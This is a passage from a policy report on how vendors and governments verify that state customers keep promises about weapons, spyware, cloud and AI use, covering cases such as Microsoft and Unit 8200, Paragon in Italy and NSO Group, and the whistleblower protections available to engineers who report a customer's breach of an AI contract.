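In February 2024, President Biden tried to strengthen the promise about conduct. National Security Memorandum 20 required governments receiving US-funded weapons to give written assurances that they would follow international humanitarian law and would not arbitrarily block American humanitarian aid. The State Department had to judge whether each assurance was credible and reliable, and it and the Pentagon had to report to Congress.

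According to the first report, in May 2024, it was reasonable to conclude that Israel had used American weapons in Gaza in ways inconsistent with humanitarian law or with best practices for protecting civilians. The report also acknowledged that Israel had not shared enough information to verify whether American weapons were involved in particular incidents. The State Department nevertheless accepted Israel's assurances as credible and reliable, which allowed deliveries under the memorandum to continue.

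These conclusions can be consistent, because a government giving an assurance is stating what it intends to do, and a few unlawful strikes do not prove that it was insincere. For the same reason, an assurance is weak evidence of what the government actually does. The United States lacked facts about specific strikes and could not get them from a signed letter.

The Trump administration rescinded the memorandum in February 2025. The older arms laws still apply, but the extra assurances and reports are no longer required.

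The war also disrupted custody monitoring. Defense News' *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025) reports an inspector general's finding that in November 2024 the Pentagon had records for only 44% of the items in Israel that needed enhanced monitoring, down from 69% before the war. The inspector general blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions. According to Dayton Daily News, the 44% refers to items available for inspection, so weapons Israel had already fired do not explain the gap.

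### Swiss and German visits

Switzerland and Germany approve some arms sales only if the buyer agrees to inspections. Switzerland adopted this condition in 2012, after Swiss hand grenades sold to the UAE turned up in Syria. It can require a buyer to promise in writing not to re-export the weapons and to let Swiss officials check that the buyer still has them. Germany began a trial of inspections in 2015, mainly for small arms sold to governments other than EU and NATO members and a few close partners. The buyer agrees to the inspections in the end-use certificate, which Germany requires before it approves the export.

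Both programs are small. Switzerland has made several dozen visits, and Germany, whose first visit was to India in 2017, usually makes only a few a year. Inspectors have mostly found the weapons where they should be. The best-known exception is Lebanon, where in 2018 Swiss officials could confirm the location of only nine of 40 assault rifles and submachine guns. Switzerland then stopped approving arms exports to Lebanon.

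Verification worked in the Lebanese case. The inspectors knew how many guns to expect and found some missing, and their government acted on the shortfall. But they were checking custody, so if all 40 guns had been in the armory, they would not have known whether guards had used them against protesters the week before. The Swiss and German programs claim to verify less than Golden Sentry does, since their main purpose is to detect weapons that have gone to someone else.

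### The case for checking custody

Custody checks can prevent serious harm even if they reveal nothing about the recipient's conduct. A stolen Stinger could bring down an airliner, and an officer who expects an annual count by serial number has a good reason not to sell one. The counts also give the recipient a reason to keep accurate inventory records.

In its letter to GAO, the Pentagon adds that recipients have a "strong self-interest" in complying because they want future weapons. It says that concerns are rare, are usually resolved through consultation, and are more likely to involve a misunderstanding about US approval than bad faith. On this view, treating recipients with more suspicion might damage the cooperation that gives American staff access to the storage sites.

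This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Nobody knows how many missiles recipients would have sold without the counts. The claim that concerns are rare is also hard to assess, because the agencies had recorded only one of five allegations in Guatemala. Officials had never examined some of the reports GAO pointed to, including a 2018 newspaper article saying that Honduran military police had injured and killed civilians with American-made rifles. They had not established whether the US government had supplied the rifles.

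Guatemala's desire for future weapons gave the Pentagon some influence, but only through equipment the Pentagon had not yet delivered. The Pentagon withheld another 38 Jeeps, worth almost $3 million. It had no authority to take back the Jeeps Guatemala had misused.

### Promises about how a customer uses AI

For an AI model, checking custody would mean establishing which units have accounts, which version they use and whether anyone has copied the weights. An agency could pass that check while one of its analysts used the model to search thousands of Americans' travel records. A vendor that says it has "verified" its customer should therefore specify whether it checked custody or use.

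An auditor could find that search in a hosted model's log, but would first have to get access to the log. The US government rarely pressed its arms customers about their conduct, even though it had written rights, staff in the country and control over future sales. An AI vendor selling to the Pentagon has much less influence, and its customer decides what is classified. The vendor would be unwise to rely on asking for records after an embarrassing report, when the customer has the most reason to refuse and the vendor may be hoping for a contract renewal.

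The contract could settle this beforehand by adapting DSCA's focused checks, which intelligence or other outside reports can prompt. Suppose a newspaper reports that a military unit used a model to monitor protesters in May. The agreed auditor would record the allegation and receive the unit's log for May within 30 days. Naming the auditor in the contract would keep allegations from going without an investigator, as the Guatemalan ones did. Records that the customer compiled itself would be labeled as such, as Ukraine's inventories are. The vendor's sales staff should have no say in whether to investigate an allegation.

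Outside reports would be a less reliable trigger for AI than for arms, though. Anyone near the embassy could see the Jeeps, and investigators can photograph bomb fragments, but a search of travel records leaves nothing in public view for a reporter to find. The auditor would therefore also need to sample the logs on a regular schedule, even without a complaint.

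## Surveillance and cloud software sold to states

Governments use commercial software to search stored phone calls and secretly break into phones, under contracts that limit how they may use it. These limits are the closest precedents for acceptable-use clauses in AI contracts. Suspected breaches by customers of the American cloud provider Microsoft and the Israeli spyware makers Paragon Solutions and NSO Group have become public.

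### Microsoft finds no evidence

Microsoft sells software, cloud services and AI services, including translation, to Israel's Ministry of Defense. Microsoft (2025) called this a standard commercial relationship and said the ministry had to follow its acceptable-use policy and AI code of conduct. These required human oversight and access controls, and prohibited using the services to harm people unlawfully. The company later said its standard terms also prohibit storing phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians.

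In February 2025, the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Israeli military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages. AP had also seen internal Microsoft data that tied several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*. In response to these reports and to employees' concerns, Microsoft conducted an internal review and hired an outside firm to do more fact-finding.

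The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May, Microsoft announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken its terms. It conceded that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did in other companies' clouds. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) noted in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* that Microsoft neither named the outside firm nor released its report. The company also would not say whether the reviewers had consulted the Israeli military. Readers therefore could not tell how thorough the review had been.

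### The leak and the second review

On August 6, the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a much more specific account. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* cites leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence. It describes a separate area of Azure where Unit 8200 kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. The documents suggest that the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, but do not show how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza.

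Microsoft said it had never been aware of the surveillance and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft was working with it on "the storage or processing of data". One intelligence source found it hard to believe that Microsoft's Israeli executives had not guessed about the surveillance, because the unit had told them it was running out of space for audio files.

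Nine days after the story appeared, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced the first results on September 25 in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The investigators worked from Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and did not open any of the ministry's files. They found support for parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain storage and AI services.

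### What the business records could show

A cloud provider has to know how much storage a customer uses, where that storage is and which services the customer runs, because it charges for them. The reported figures come to about 58 megabytes per hour of audio, a normal size for a compressed recording. Video or backups could fill the same space, but intercepted calls are a likely explanation if a signals intelligence unit stores that much data, pays for large amounts of machine translation and writes emails about audio files.

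Such records could not show whose calls the unit had stored, how it had collected them, or whether anyone had used a particular call to choose a target. Smith thanked the Guardian because some of its sources had information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments."

The reviewers in May had also read company documents, and much of the evidence that Covington used probably existed by then. Covington had the advantage of knowing which unit, country and kind of data to look for. An AI vendor that can see only usage volumes and account names might therefore learn more by asking which accounts' use of translation far exceeds what their stated purpose requires than by asking whether anyone has misused its model.

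Microsoft did not declare a breach. AP reported that the company had found evidence of use that violated its terms, but Smith wrote only that the evidence "supports elements of" the Guardian's reporting. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms. Microsoft has not described any reply. It appears to have acted on a strong suspicion that the ministry did not dispel.

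### The recordings leave Europe

Much of the data may already have been gone when Covington started work. In December 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) complained to Ireland's data protection regulator, using internal Microsoft files from whistleblowers. According to the Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025), the allegation is that the ministry began a bulk transfer to Israel the day after the Guardian's story, and that Microsoft helped by raising the limits on how much data the ministry could move at once. ICCL argued that Microsoft had hindered its own investigation by doing so.

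Microsoft replied that the customer owned the data and had chosen to move it, and that the transfer "in no way impeded" the investigation. This is plausible for the investigation Microsoft chose to do, since bills and emails remain after a customer removes its files. But the transfer also made it harder for European regulators to get the recordings, which they might have been able to demand access to. Al-Monitor's *Microsoft faces complaint in EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025) covers a similar complaint by the campaign group Eko and reports that the Irish regulator was still assessing the matter. An AI contract could reduce this problem by requiring both sides to stop deleting or moving logs once someone makes a credible allegation.

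### What Microsoft's headquarters did not know

The head of Microsoft Israel, Alon Haimovich, left in May 2026. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that investigators from headquarters had visited the Israeli office to examine its sales to the ministry and a claim that local managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The investigators reportedly found use by other units that Microsoft considered a violation. Several managers in the office's governance department also left. If this account is right, some of the missing evidence was already inside the company, but much of the account comes from unnamed sources, and Microsoft declined to comment.

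Microsoft's final report does not mention the departures, as The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) pointed out. The report says that Covington's factual findings did not change after September, and lists five follow-up steps, including closer review of national security contracts before signing. In early June, אדלסון (2026) reported in *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200* that the measures would apply to security agencies worldwide.

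One of the five steps is a review of how Microsoft oversees employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. An employee with an Israeli clearance might be legally unable to tell headquarters what the customer is doing, much like OpenAI's cleared staff at the Pentagon.

It is also unclear how much surveillance Microsoft stopped. The company would not tell AP how it would prevent the military from moving the work to any of the hundreds of other Azure subscriptions the military holds, and an Israeli official said the decision had done no operational damage. In Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025), six rights groups urged Microsoft to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities. Microsoft says the ministry has since stored the data with another provider.

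### Paragon's contract with Italy

Paragon makes Graphite, spyware that gives a government access to a phone's contents, including encrypted messages. The company had tried to present itself as a virtuous member of its industry, according to Value the Markets' *US-backed Israeli company's spyware used to target European journalists, Citizen Lab finds*. It supplied Graphite to Italy's foreign and domestic intelligence agencies, AISE and AISI. Their contract prohibited using it against journalists and human rights activists, according to L'Indipendente's *Attivisti sorvegliati e giornalisti spiati dallo Stato italiano* (2025).

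Osservatorio Nessuno's *Italy's intelligence oversight committee COPASIR report on Graphite spyware* (2025) explains that each operator had to enter a username and password, and that the system recorded each operation in a database and an audit register. The Italian agencies held these logs but could not delete the data without the involvement of Paragon, the vendor. This is better than a log the customer can edit. However, Paragon still needed the agencies' cooperation to find out whom they had targeted.

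The suspected breach came to light in January 2025, when WhatsApp announced that it had detected attacks on about 90 people and had warned them. Graphite's operators had used the messaging service to reach their targets. The targets included Francesco Cancellato, editor-in-chief of the Italian news site Fanpage, and Luca Casarini, a founder of a charity that rescues migrants at sea. Less than a week later, the Guardian reported that Paragon had ended its business with Italy, according to ANSA's *Casarini says will file complaint on Paragon case* (2025).

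Italian officials gave a different account of how the contract ended. According to the parliamentary report, quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore, the agencies suspended their use of Graphite on February 14 and later decided to terminate the contract. Paragon told Haaretz in June that it had offered the government and parliament a way to check whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato, and that it cancelled the contracts when they chose not to proceed. LaPresse's *Spyware Paragon contract with Italy cancelled over Cancellato case* (2025) reports that Paragon was still willing to cooperate if the Italian authorities formally asked.

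Italy's intelligence services objected that the check would have exposed their operations to a private foreign company. The objection is serious, and the Pentagon could make the same one to an AI vendor. But Paragon says it ended the contracts because the customer would not let it check for a breach, not because it had proved one. US export officials can similarly restrict a buyer whose government will not allow a visit.

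### The parliamentary inquiry

Italy already had a body that could examine the agencies' records without involving Paragon. COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, held eight hearings and made four site visits, including one to each agency, according to its report to the Italian Parliament. In conclusions published in June 2025, the committee confirmed that the agencies had monitored Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, another activist from the charity, and it considered the surveillance lawful. It found no evidence that either agency had targeted Cancellato.

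Whether monitoring the two activists breached the contract depends on the contract's wording. The government maintained that the agencies had monitored the men over possible links to irregular immigration, not because they were human rights activists. The agencies apparently breached the contract if it prohibited monitoring activists for any reason, but they could argue that they had complied if it only prohibited targeting people for their activism. The customer's logs would be the same under either reading.

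The finding about Cancellato depends on how thoroughly the committee examined the logs. Osservatorio Nessuno asked whether the committee had trusted what the system's graphical interface showed. Ynetnews' *Paragon spyware scandal deepens as Italy faces cover-up allegations* reported criticism that the committee had played down the targeting of journalists.

In March 2026, Italian prosecutors said they had independently confirmed that someone had hacked Cancellato and two immigration activists, Casarini and Caccia, at the same time in late 2024. This suggested that all three were part of one "infection campaign," according to Kirchgaessner and Giuffrida (2026), in *Italian activists and journalist targeted by spyware in 2024, prosecutors confirm*. The government denies any involvement in the hacking of Cancellato. The shared timing casts doubt on that denial, since the agencies admitted monitoring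 the two activists, but it does not prove who hacked Cancellato. COPASIR may have missed an entry, or another Graphite customer may have been responsible. Paragon could probably narrow this down if its technical records show which customer's system carried out the attack.

### How outsiders detect spyware

Technology companies and independent researchers have detected many spyware attacks without any access to the customer's logs. The work usually goes as follows:

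1. A company such as WhatsApp or Apple notices unusual traffic on its own systems, identifies the accounts that the attacker tried to reach, and warns their owners.
2. The owner of a phone gives it, or a copy of its data, to specialists. The best known are at Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, and Amnesty International's Security Lab.
3. The specialists look for traces that the spyware left behind, such as the names of programs that ran, crash records and connections to unfamiliar servers.
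4. They compare these with traces from earlier cases and with servers that they have already linked to a spyware company.

A match can be strong evidence that a particular company's product infected a phone on a particular date. In June 2025, Citizen Lab found evidence of Graphite on the iPhones of two European journalists, one of them Cancellato's colleague Ciro Pellegrino. A single attacker account had contacted both phones, which suggested that the same Paragon customer had targeted both, but the researchers could not identify that customer.

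A phone with no traces may still have been infected, because phones routinely overwrite their records. Citizen Lab could not confirm an infection on Cancellato's Android phone in 2025, but warned that this did not rule one out. The prosecutors' later finding supports that warning.

### NSO Group's claims about its audits

NSO Group makes Pegasus, which can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone. NSO says it sells only to government agencies, which promise to use Pegasus only against terrorism and serious crime. It also says that customers run the system and that it cannot see whom they target. If NSO investigates a complaint, the customer must hand over its logs, and NSO can suspend a customer that refuses. On paper, this is one of the strongest inspection rights any vendor has described.

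In 2021, NSO reported that it had disconnected five customers since 2016 after investigating misuse, and had lost more than $100 million in revenue as a result. In a later report, it said it had suspended or terminated six customers and lost $57 million. NSO did not name the customers, and no independent auditor confirmed the figures. Its January 2026 report omitted such totals.

A British court case provides the best evidence that NSO sometimes acts against misuse. In August 2020, Cherie Blair, a lawyer advising NSO, called the solicitor of Princess Haya, the former wife of Dubai's ruler, Sheikh Mohammed. Blair warned that someone might have used Pegasus against the princess and her solicitor. Citizen Lab had independently found signs of the same hacking and passed on a warning that day. In 2021, the High Court concluded that agents of Dubai or the United Arab Emirates had probably hacked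 the phones with the sheikh's express or implied authority, which he denied. NSO told the court that it had shut down the customer's system. It is unclear from the public record what first alerted NSO.

NSO's denials are harder to check. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018, NSO's chief executive, Shalev Hulio, said the company had checked and that its technology had nothing to do with the killing. Amnesty's lab later found traces of Pegasus, dating from four days after the murder, on the phone of Khashoggi's fiancée, Hatice Cengiz. The traces do not prove that Pegasus played a part in the murder, and NSO has continued to deny it, but nobody outside NSO and its customers has seen the records the denial is based on.

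WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 after detecting an attack on about 1,400 users over roughly two weeks. Citizen Lab identified more than 100 of them, or at least 7%, as journalists, activists and other members of civil society. Whether targeting them breached a customer's contract with NSO would also depend on why the customer chose them.

The lawsuit gave outsiders a rare look inside NSO. Court filings unsealed in 2024 show that NSO had cut off ten customers for misuse, which roughly matches its own reports. WhatsApp cited testimony from NSO employees to argue that customers did little more than enter a phone number and that NSO's system did the rest. The testimony undermines NSO's claim that it plays no part in operations, but a company can design an automated attack without knowing who each target is.

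A federal judge found NSO liable to WhatsApp in December 2024 and penalized it for failing to produce its code as ordered. NSO had offered to show some code only to an Israeli citizen in Israel. A jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million in 2025, which the judge reduced to roughly $4 million. The case concerned WhatsApp's rights, so the court did not have to decide whether any government had broken its contract with NSO or whether NSO's audits worked.

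### Who found the problem

| Case | Who detected it | What they had | What the vendor's or customer's records added | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Unit 8200 | Reporters, with help from insiders | Interviews and leaked documents | Microsoft's records supported parts of the story | What the stored files contained |
| Paragon and Italy | WhatsApp | Attacks visible on its own service | The agencies' records confirmed surveillance of two activists | Who hacked Cancellato |
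| NSO and the 1,400 WhatsApp users | WhatsApp, then Citizen Lab | Attacks on the service and the targets' identities | Little that became public | Which customers chose most of the targets, and why |
| NSO and Princess Haya | Citizen Lab and NSO, apparently separately | Network traces; NSO's evidence is not public | NSO said it shut down the customer's system | How NSO first learned of it |

The first evidence tended to be a leak or a trace outside the customer's control, and the vendor then checked its own records or asked for the customer's. The customer's logs were rarely the starting point, even when the vendor had a contractual right to see them. Microsoft acted 50 days after the Guardian's story, but official findings took longer. Italian prosecutors confirmed the hacking of Cancellato 13 months after WhatsApp's warning, and WhatsApp waited five years for a ruling against NSO.

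An AI search of travel records would probably leave fewer clues than spyware, because the people in the records receive no suspicious message and have no infected phone for Citizen Lab to examine. Evidence of misuse would have to come from insiders, whose legal protection is a separate problem, or from the vendor's figures on volume and type of use. Microsoft's case is therefore a better guide to AI contracts than the spyware cases, as long as the vendor or its cloud partner hosts the model.

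These cases also can't show how often customers break their limits, because the table omits breaches that went undetected and those that a vendor or agency found and kept quiet. Suppose governments committed 100 breaches, of which reporters exposed five and internal auditors found 20 and kept them secret. The public would know of only the five found by reporters and might wrongly conclude that internal audits never work. Nobody knows how many breaches there have been at any of the three companies, so a long period without a scandal is poor evidence that a customer has kept its promises.

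## Insiders who report a breach

Insiders often know things that a usage log cannot show, as the leaks about Microsoft and Unit 8200 demonstrated. A log might show that an analyst asked a model to combine the location records of 3,000 people, but not that the analyst's commander wanted the names of protest organizers, that a lawyer had approved the request by phone, or that another agency detained four of them a week later. Someone probably knows each of these facts but may lose a job or a security clearance by reporting it.

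US law protects many insiders who report a breach, but mainly when the breach also violates the law. An acceptable-use clause matters most when it forbids something the law allows, and insiders who report that kind of breach have the weakest protection.

### Who would know

The operator who types a prompt usually knows who ordered the work and what happened to the answer. An agency lawyer may have read a full description of the project to judge whether it was legal, but has a duty of confidentiality to the agency and may never have compared the project with the vendor's contract. The integrator's engineers know which databases the platform searches because they connected them. They also receive requests for new features, so before anyone runs a search, they may learn that a unit wants to sort people by the rallies they attended.

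The vendor's engineers may also be present where the military uses its models. OpenAI's February 27 contract document allows the company's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings," The Intercept reported. An engineer who is asked to fix a bad answer will probably see the prompt and hear what the unit wanted. The 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI also allowed the Department to brief the companies on its missions, so some of their other employees may know what the models are for.

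### A breach that the lawyers call lawful

Suppose a contract contains the sample clause suggested earlier, which bars the customer from searching the records of more than 50 US persons for one project in 30 days. One of the vendor's engineers has a security clearance and works at a combatant command. While fixing a fault, the engineer sees that a team has used the model to search the location records of 3,000 Americans, with no court order or emergency. The command's lawyer explains that the search is lawful because the government bought the data.

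The main law protecting the engineer is section 4701 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. It forbids defense contractors to fire, demote or otherwise punish employees for reporting certain kinds of misconduct. An online copy of the U.S. Code's *Contractor employees* section, last checked for updates on November 11, 2026, has the same opening text. The employee must reasonably believe that the information is evidence of one of the following:

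- gross mismanagement of a Department contract or grant
- serious waste of the Department's money
- abuse of authority in connection with such a contract or grant
- a violation of "law, rule, or regulation" related to a Department contract or grant
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

Breach of contract is not on the list, so the engineer's best argument is probably abuse of authority, which the law defines as an "arbitrary and capricious" use of authority that is inconsistent with the Department's mission or with "the successful performance of a Department contract." The Department ran a kind of search it had promised not to run, but it would reply that a decision made on a lawyer's advice is not arbitrary. The engineer's argument would be stronger if the lawyer had considered surveillance law but ignored the contract.

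The engineer could also argue that the lawyer is wrong, since the law requires only a reasonable belief. Government lawyers have been wrong about surveillance before. They defended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records for years, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorized it. But an engineer who accepts that the search was legal and objects only to the broken promise can't make this argument.

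The law would more easily cover a report of a forbidden weapon, because a weapon that attacks without human control could endanger public safety. A search of location records mainly threatens privacy, which the law does not list.

Congress wrote these protections largely with dishonest contractors in mind, but here the government has broken a promise to its contractor. The False Claims Act, which protects and rewards people who expose fraud against the government, is little help for the same reason.

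Section 4701 also may not cover every AI deal. It applies to contracts and grants but does not mention other transaction agreements. The Pentagon announced OpenAI's original 2025 award as one of these agreements, so the engineer's lawyer would have to argue that Congress meant "contract" to include them.

### Whom the engineer may tell

Section 4701 protects reports to members of Congress and representatives of its committees, inspectors general, GAO, Department employees who oversee the contract, law enforcement officials, courts and grand juries. It also protects reports to people at the engineer's company whose job is to investigate or address misconduct, but it does not list journalists.

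The engineer may therefore report to the vendor, but may not be free to include classified details. Section 4712 of the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts*, which gives similar protection to employees of civilian agencies' contractors, states that it creates no new right to disclose classified information. The engineer can share such details only through a secure channel and with people who have both clearance and a need to know, which may rule out the vendor's chief executive and even a company lawyer with clearance. A message as vague as "they broke the surveillance limit" could reveal something classified.

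The safest first step is probably to contact the Defense Department's inspector general, whose hotline can receive classified complaints. The inspector general could obtain the log and question the team without telling the vendor. But if the office asks only whether the search was legal, it may agree with the command's lawyer and close the case. The engineer should therefore cite the clause and explain why breaking it was an abuse of authority.

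The engineer could also go to a member or cleared staff of one of the armed services committees. The Trump administration has made contractors' dealings with Congress riskier through a November 20, 2026, executive order on congressional requests to contractors. *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says* (Will, 2026) reported that agencies should consider ending contracts with companies that fail to notify the White House of such requests, or debarring them from federal work. Companies must also withhold whatever the administration considers privileged, according to *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress* (Wakeman, 2026).

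In *Trump's new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress' oversight authority* (2026), the procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman objected that contractors would have to choose between risking their business now and facing contempt proceedings later. An executive order cannot repeal section 4701, so an engineer who approaches a committee independently should keep that section's protection. But if the committee then asked the vendor for documents, the vendor would have to alert the White House, and that alert could expose the engineer.

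### If the engineer is punished

An engineer fired for reporting a breach has three years to complain to the inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The head of the agency then has 30 days to decide whether to order the vendor to reinstate the engineer, with back pay and legal costs. If the agency head refuses, or 210 days pass without an order, the engineer can usually sue the vendor in federal court and ask for a jury. The vendor cannot make employees waive these rights.

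These remedies work best if the vendor wanted to punish the engineer. Here, the Department has more reason than the vendor to do so, but its own leadership makes the first decision on the complaint, and the engineer can sue only the vendor. The vendor cannot excuse a reprisal by showing that an official requested it, unless the official had the authority to order it and left the vendor no choice. An order to remove the engineer from a military site might qualify for this exception.

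The Department could also suspend the engineer's clearance, which would end their classified work even if the vendor offered them another job. A separate federal law forbids officials from using clearance decisions to punish people for making protected reports. But appeals stay mostly within the executive branch because the Supreme Court held in 1988 that courts generally may not review the merits of clearance decisions.

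The operator and the agency lawyer are government employees or service members, so they rely on other laws, which also focus on illegality, mismanagement and abuse. They may face new restrictions too. Wagner (2026) reports in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* that in September the administration was considering far wider use of nondisclosure agreements for federal employees.

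### The contractor bills in Congress

Congress has nearly closed some of these gaps. The Senate passed a contractor whistleblower bill by unanimous consent on May 21 (U.S. Senate, 2026). The House passed its own version by voice vote on July 20 (House Oversight Democrats, *Ranking Member Robert Garcia and Chairman James Comer Pass Bipartisan Bill*, 2026).

Both bills would take away officials' authority to ask a contractor for a reprisal and remove the exception for mandatory orders. The head of the agency could propose discipline for an official who asked for a reprisal. The bills would also extend protection to violations related to subcontracts, which matters because a vendor often supplies the military through an integrator. They would count contractors and subcontractors as "protected individuals," so an integrator might not be able to drop a vendor for reporting misuse.

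Neither bill adds breach of contract to the list. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026) and the Senate bill would both protect someone who refuses an order to violate a "law, rule, or regulation." An engineer who refused to help with a lawful search that broke the contract would still have to rely on another argument.

The two versions differ on intelligence work. Sections 4701 and 4712 exclude intelligence agencies, as well as reports by those agencies' contractors about intelligence activities or anything they discovered while working for the agency. The Senate version would delete these exclusions and the House version would keep them, which is why the chambers still had to agree on a text, according to FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors*. Newsroom America reported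 that a Senate bill with the same title was on the House floor schedule for November 30.

### Channels for intelligence agencies

If the engineer worked for the National Security Agency instead of a combatant command, section 4701 would not apply. That situation should not arise under OpenAI's current deal, which the company says does not cover the Department's intelligence agencies.

The engineer would instead use the channel that Congress created in 1998 for "urgent concerns." These include violations of law and serious or flagrant problems with classified intelligence activities, but not differences of opinion about policy. Breaking a surveillance limit could qualify as a serious problem even if the search was lawful, though the agency might answer that the engineer just disagrees with its policy.

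Under this procedure, an inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the agency head has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not forward the complaint, the employee may contact the committees directly, after notifying the agency head and getting instructions on how to do so securely. Another law protects contractors' employees against reprisals but leaves enforcement to the president.

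The 2019 complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president shows how an insider's report can be kept from Congress. The inspector general considered the complaint urgent and credible, but Justice Department lawyers concluded that its subject fell outside the law, so the acting director of national intelligence withheld it. The intelligence committees received it only after a public fight of nearly two weeks. An agency could similarly argue that the breach of a contractual limit falls outside the legal definition of an urgent concern.

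### Laws written for AI

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of companies that develop the most advanced models. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that it protects safety warnings only if they concern catastrophic risks, defined as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The search of 3,000 people's records falls far below that threshold. SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity by the federal government, so the lawyer's opinion that the activity is lawful could remove protection even from a warning about weapons. Employees may report a developer's violations of SB 53 itself, but a customer's breach of the contract is not one of them.

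Senator Chuck Grassley's proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act has a lower threshold. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues consider this its most important feature, because many serious AI risks are still legal. Grassley has argued that AI companies' severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

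Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists no action on the bill since May 15, 2025, when the Senate sent it to committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Congress was still working on the defense bill in early December. Even under the amendment, the engineer would have to show that the search created a danger, not just that it broke a promise.

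The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who report violations of data protection law and, since August 2026, of the AI Act. If a bank's contract forbids tracking customers without their consent, an employee who reports such tracking would probably be protected, because the bank may also have broken data protection law. If the contract is stricter than the law and the bank has broken only the contract, the directive does not cover the breach. The directive is also of little use for military AI, because the AI Act exempts purely military systems and the directive leaves rules on classified information to national governments.

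| Rules | Status | Does breach of a contractual limit count? |
|---|---|---|
| Sections 4701 and 4712 | In force | Not by itself; may count as an abuse of authority |
| Channel for intelligence agencies | In force | Not named; may count as a serious problem |
| SB 53 | In force | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Only if the breach also creates a serious danger or violates federal law |
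| EU Whistleblower Directive | In force | Only if the conduct also violates EU law that the directive covers |

### What happens to people who report

Most of the evidence comes from outside AI. In surveys by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a nonprofit, 79% of American employees who reported misconduct in 2020 said they had suffered retaliation, compared with 44% in 2017. Such a large change in three years suggests the measure is unreliable, but both figures are high.

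Employees rarely win when they seek a remedy. The law professor Richard Moberly studied the first three years of complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees who report corporate fraud, and found that employees won 3.6% of the cases that investigators decided. Many lost because the law did not cover their situation, and someone who reports a breach of contract runs the same risk. Cases can also take a long time. GAO found in 2015 that the Pentagon inspector general's investigations of reprisals against service members averaged 526 days, almost three times the target.

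An employee can be right about misconduct and still fail to prove retaliation, so low success rates for retaliation claims do not show that the original reports were wrong. In 2023, the typical company in a survey by the compliance firm NAVEX confirmed about 45% of the internal reports it investigated. These were mostly ordinary workplace complaints, so the rate for classified AI projects could be quite different.

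Two OpenAI cases show how insiders at an AI company can come under pressure. In 2024, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In January 2026, the company fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, which is a warning to her former colleagues.

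### The case against wide channels

Agencies have good reasons to limit who may hear about classified work, since each additional recipient could leak the information or attract a foreign spy. Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed the phone records program in 2013, but he also took many documents about foreign intelligence and military matters that had nothing to do with Americans' privacy.

Insiders can also be wrong. The engineer might not know that a court had authorized the search, or that the 3,000 records belonged to people abroad. Suppose a command runs 10,000 projects a year, and 10 of them break the contract. If insiders report six of the 10 and mistakenly report one in every 1,000 permitted projects, investigators will receive about 16 reports, six of them correct. A cleared investigator can manage that number. If insiders mistakenly reported one in 100 permitted projects, there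 would be about 100 false reports, and investigating them could expose operations and take officers away from urgent work.

These are strong arguments against letting the engineer tell the whole company, but weaker ones against letting the engineer report to one cleared person who cannot stop an operation. Without such a person to report to, an engineer who feels ignored may be more likely to go to the press.

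### A workable channel

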